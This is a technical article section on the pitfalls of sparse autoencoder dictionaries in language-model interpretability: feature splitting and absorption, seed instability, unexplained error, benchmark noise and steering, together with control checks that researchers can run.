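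The frozen decoder is the most useful control for studying superposition. If its columns are drawn uniformly at random, their cosines follow the random baseline exactly, and the overlap plot contains no information about the model. Yet its latents can still support a probe, because the encoder and thresholds can adapt during training. Good labels and probing scores therefore don't show that a dictionary's overlap plot reflects the model.

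Some tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Using a task in which GPT-2 small identifies who received an object, Makelov and colleagues tested whether editing a few latents could change the model's behaviour as much as replacing the activation with one from a different prompt. Shi and colleagues report that dictionaries with frozen decoders did markedly worse than trained ones. Limiting the number of edited latents probably makes this test harder to pass, because enough random directions can approximate almost any change.

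### Splitting and absorption

Even a well-trained dictionary may divide up the activations differently from the model. In feature splitting, several latents share one feature. Makelov and colleagues found an example of this in the same GPT-2 task, where a binary property was spread over at least ten latents. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts, and these sets were mostly separate and had no obvious meaning.

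Feature splitting could reflect finer distinctions that the model makes, but the training objective can also cause it. Makelov and colleagues generated data from two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, with only two true features. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary with two, for almost every strength of the sparsity penalty they tried.

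Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens and a dictionary splits it evenly among ten latents that never fire together. The density histogram then shows ten latents at 0.1% instead of one at 1%. If their decoder columns are similar, the map shows an extra cluster and the overlap plot shows 45 extra pairs with high cosine similarity. Each plot would suggest a crowded group of rare features.

In absorption, as with "snake" earlier, a general latent does not fire when a more specific one does. The L1 penalty favours this because it grows with total activation. Suppose that on the word "short", one latent for the initial letter and another for the word each have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If their directions are perpendicular, a single latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41.

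Shi and colleagues describe a case in Gemma 2 2B in which one latent generally fires on words beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent for that word fires instead. When researchers removed the "short" latent, the model's score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 relative to the average of the other letters. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the "begins with S" part of the latent's direction.

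The "short" latent had a surprisingly small cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for words beginning with S. Chance produces overlaps of that size in a dictionary with 65,536 random directions, so a cosine histogram would hardly reveal the absorption. A co-activation plot would be misleading, because the general latent for words beginning with S doesn't fire with the "short" latent on "short", even though the word begins with S. The general latent's density would also be too low.

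Estimated absorption rates reach about 35% in some dictionaries. These estimates depend on thresholds set by hand. They also come from spelling tests, so they may not apply to other kinds of feature.

### Different seeds and dictionary sizes

SAE training starts from random values determined by a seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. Every run used the same data in the same order, so only the starting values differed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run had a decoder column whose cosine similarity with the latent's own was at least 0.7.

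On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). A map from any one seed would therefore contain roughly 1,600 latents that almost no other run reproduces.

The unstable latents fired less often, with an average density of 0.18% compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, so the left side of a density histogram is likely to depend more on the seed. Their labels also mentioned fragments of words much more often. They mattered less to the model too, since removing unstable latents from the reconstruction did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones. That ratio roughly compensated for the difference in density.

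Individual unstable latents didn't reappear in other runs, but the region they occupied largely did. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best captured the decoder columns of the unstable latents from one run. It captured the unstable columns from the other runs almost as well. The SAEs seem to describe the same region of the activation space with different sets of directions.

The researchers estimate that this region, the one the unstable latents use, spans about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions. Even a random subspace that large would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. A classifier trained to recognize unstable latents from their decoder columns provides better evidence. It worked about equally well on the run it was trained on and on other runs, with an F1 score of around 0.7 out of 1.

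An experiment with known features shows how this can happen. The researchers placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When many features share a plane, different sets of directions can reconstruct their sums about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this may not explain every unstable latent in a language model.

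If the same thing happens in a real layer, a cluster on a map may reappear from run to run even if the individual points in it don't. The cosines between latents in that cluster would change with each run, so a researcher should avoid interpreting any single cosine.

Longer training reduced the instability, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE mattered more. With roughly 60 active latents, an SAE with an L1 penalty had 0.3% unstable latents and a JumpReLU SAE had 3.4%. TopK, which had recovered by far the most features in the synthetic tests, was among the least stable. A stable method therefore isn't necessarily accurate, since a consistent bias can produce the same wrong directions every time.

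Changing the size of the dictionary raises a similar problem. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that added latents from a large dictionary to a smaller one that had no close match for them. The reconstruction error fell by about 10%, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. But the larger dictionary's latents weren't necessarily basic units. A second SAE, trained on the 49,152 decoder columns of a GPT-2 dictionary, explained 55% of their variance using about four of its own latents per column. Some columns may combine several simpler features, though the experiment didn't test whether the model uses those simpler features.

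### What the dictionary leaves out

A latent plot also can't show anything the dictionary doesn't represent. Researchers call the missing part of the activations "dark matter", but they use the name for several quantities that can't be converted into one another.

The most common measure is unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each left at most 35% unexplained. This measures the size of the missing part, not its effect on the output, and the swaps with the Jacobian lens showed that a small part of the activation can have a large effect.

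Another measure is how predictable the error is. In a paper separate from their work on circles, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear function to predict the error vector h − ĥ from the activation h. If the error were pure noise, the function could not predict it. According to Shi and colleagues, the predictions had an average R² of 0.15 to 0.72 on public dictionaries, depending on the dictionary's size and L0. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95.

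The error therefore has structure, and tokens that a small dictionary reconstructs badly tend to be hard for larger ones too. Engels and colleagues suggest that activations may include a dense component, which a sparse sum can't represent well. But being able to predict the error doesn't show which features are missing. Nor does an R² of 0.5 mean that half of the unexplained variance has been accounted for, because this R² averages the scores of all the coordinates, regardless of how much each one varies.

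A third way to measure omissions is the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through error nodes, which represent the parts of the computation that the transcoder didn't reproduce. Anthropic measured this in an 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents. Paths from the input to the output that avoided every error node carried 61% of the total influence, so the other 39% passed through at least one. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% of the influence avoided error nodes.

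Much of this improvement probably comes from shorter paths. The share of influence that avoids error nodes at a single step was similar, at 0.78 for separate transcoders and 0.80 for the cross-layer one, but the average path fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If every step were independent, the chance of avoiding all error nodes would be 0.78^3.7, or 40%, for the longer path and 0.80^2.3, or 60%, for the shorter one, which is close to the measured values. So transcoders with the same error at each step can leave very different shares of the computation unexplained, depending on how long the paths are.

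### Benchmark scores and steering

Researchers often use SAEBench to choose between dictionaries. Chanin, who helped develop the benchmark, audited six of its tests in 2026. He evaluated the same Gemma 2 2B dictionary five times with different random seeds, tracked the scores of other SAEs as they trained, and compared some of the scores with the ground truth in synthetic data.

Two tests did badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most relevant to one concept and checks whether this harms a classifier for that concept more than classifiers for related ones. The dictionary scored 0.094 on average with 50 latents removed, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and checks whether removing latents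 reduces the bias.

When these two tests removed 500 latents, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained. Shi and colleagues report that, on synthetic data, spurious correlation removal ranked a dictionary with perfect directions and activations below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either test to evaluate SAEs.

The other tests were better but still did not distinguish similar dictionaries well. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. The variants differed by clearly more than the noise on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored highest with each seed. The most reliable of the remaining tests was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Small differences in benchmark scores, especially from a single run, are therefore a poor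 basis for choosing a dictionary to plot.

Researchers also disagree about how well SAEs can steer a model. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, SAEs did worse than prompting and other simple methods. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled forum posts to choose latents and tuned the strength for each one. Their results came close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but prompting still did better. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also found that selecting latents first improved steering in three models, so some of the poor results may come from the choice of latents and labels rather than the directions.

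### Checks a user can run

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with random directions. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three controls on the same data as the real dictionary and comparing every score used as evidence. The same method works for plots, but it tests different things in different plots. A map of decoder columns should lose its clusters when the columns are random, while a map of label embeddings may keep them because it doesn't use the directions.

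A random-model control trains the SAE in the same way, but on a language model with the same architecture and random weights. When Gerasimov and colleagues did this with GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. If a pattern in a plot also appears with the random model, it probably comes from the text or the SAE rather than from anything the language model learned.

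Training several dictionaries with different seeds also helps. The software can match their latents by cosine similarity and mark the ones that don't reappear, or leave them off the map. For a cluster, it can test whether the subspace from one run contains the matching columns from another, using a random subspace of the same dimension as the baseline. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, selected the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE had fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

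Researchers can test any claim about how many features a layer has by varying the number of latents. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison on a four-layer language model in which the number of live latents in transcoders rose with the size of the dictionary. In such cases, the count mainly reflects the researcher's choice of dictionary size. A group of latents that merges in a smaller dictionary and splits again in a larger one is better described as a group than as a fixed number of features.

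These controls are practical for small models. Korznikov and colleagues trained each dictionary in about 12 hours on one A100, so three frozen controls and three extra seeds would take about three days. For a model the size of Kimi K2 Thinking, a researcher might be able to run them only with a smaller dictionary or fewer tokens.

These checks cannot show that the model uses a direction. That requires an intervention, in which the user changes the latent's value and checks for a specific effect that the label predicts, on ordinary examples as well as the strongest ones. Interventions need a control too, since the dictionary with nearly random directions scored as well as the trained one on RAVEL. A comparison is more informative when the user can change only a few latents in each dictionary, as in the GPT-2 task where the frozen decoder did markedly worse.
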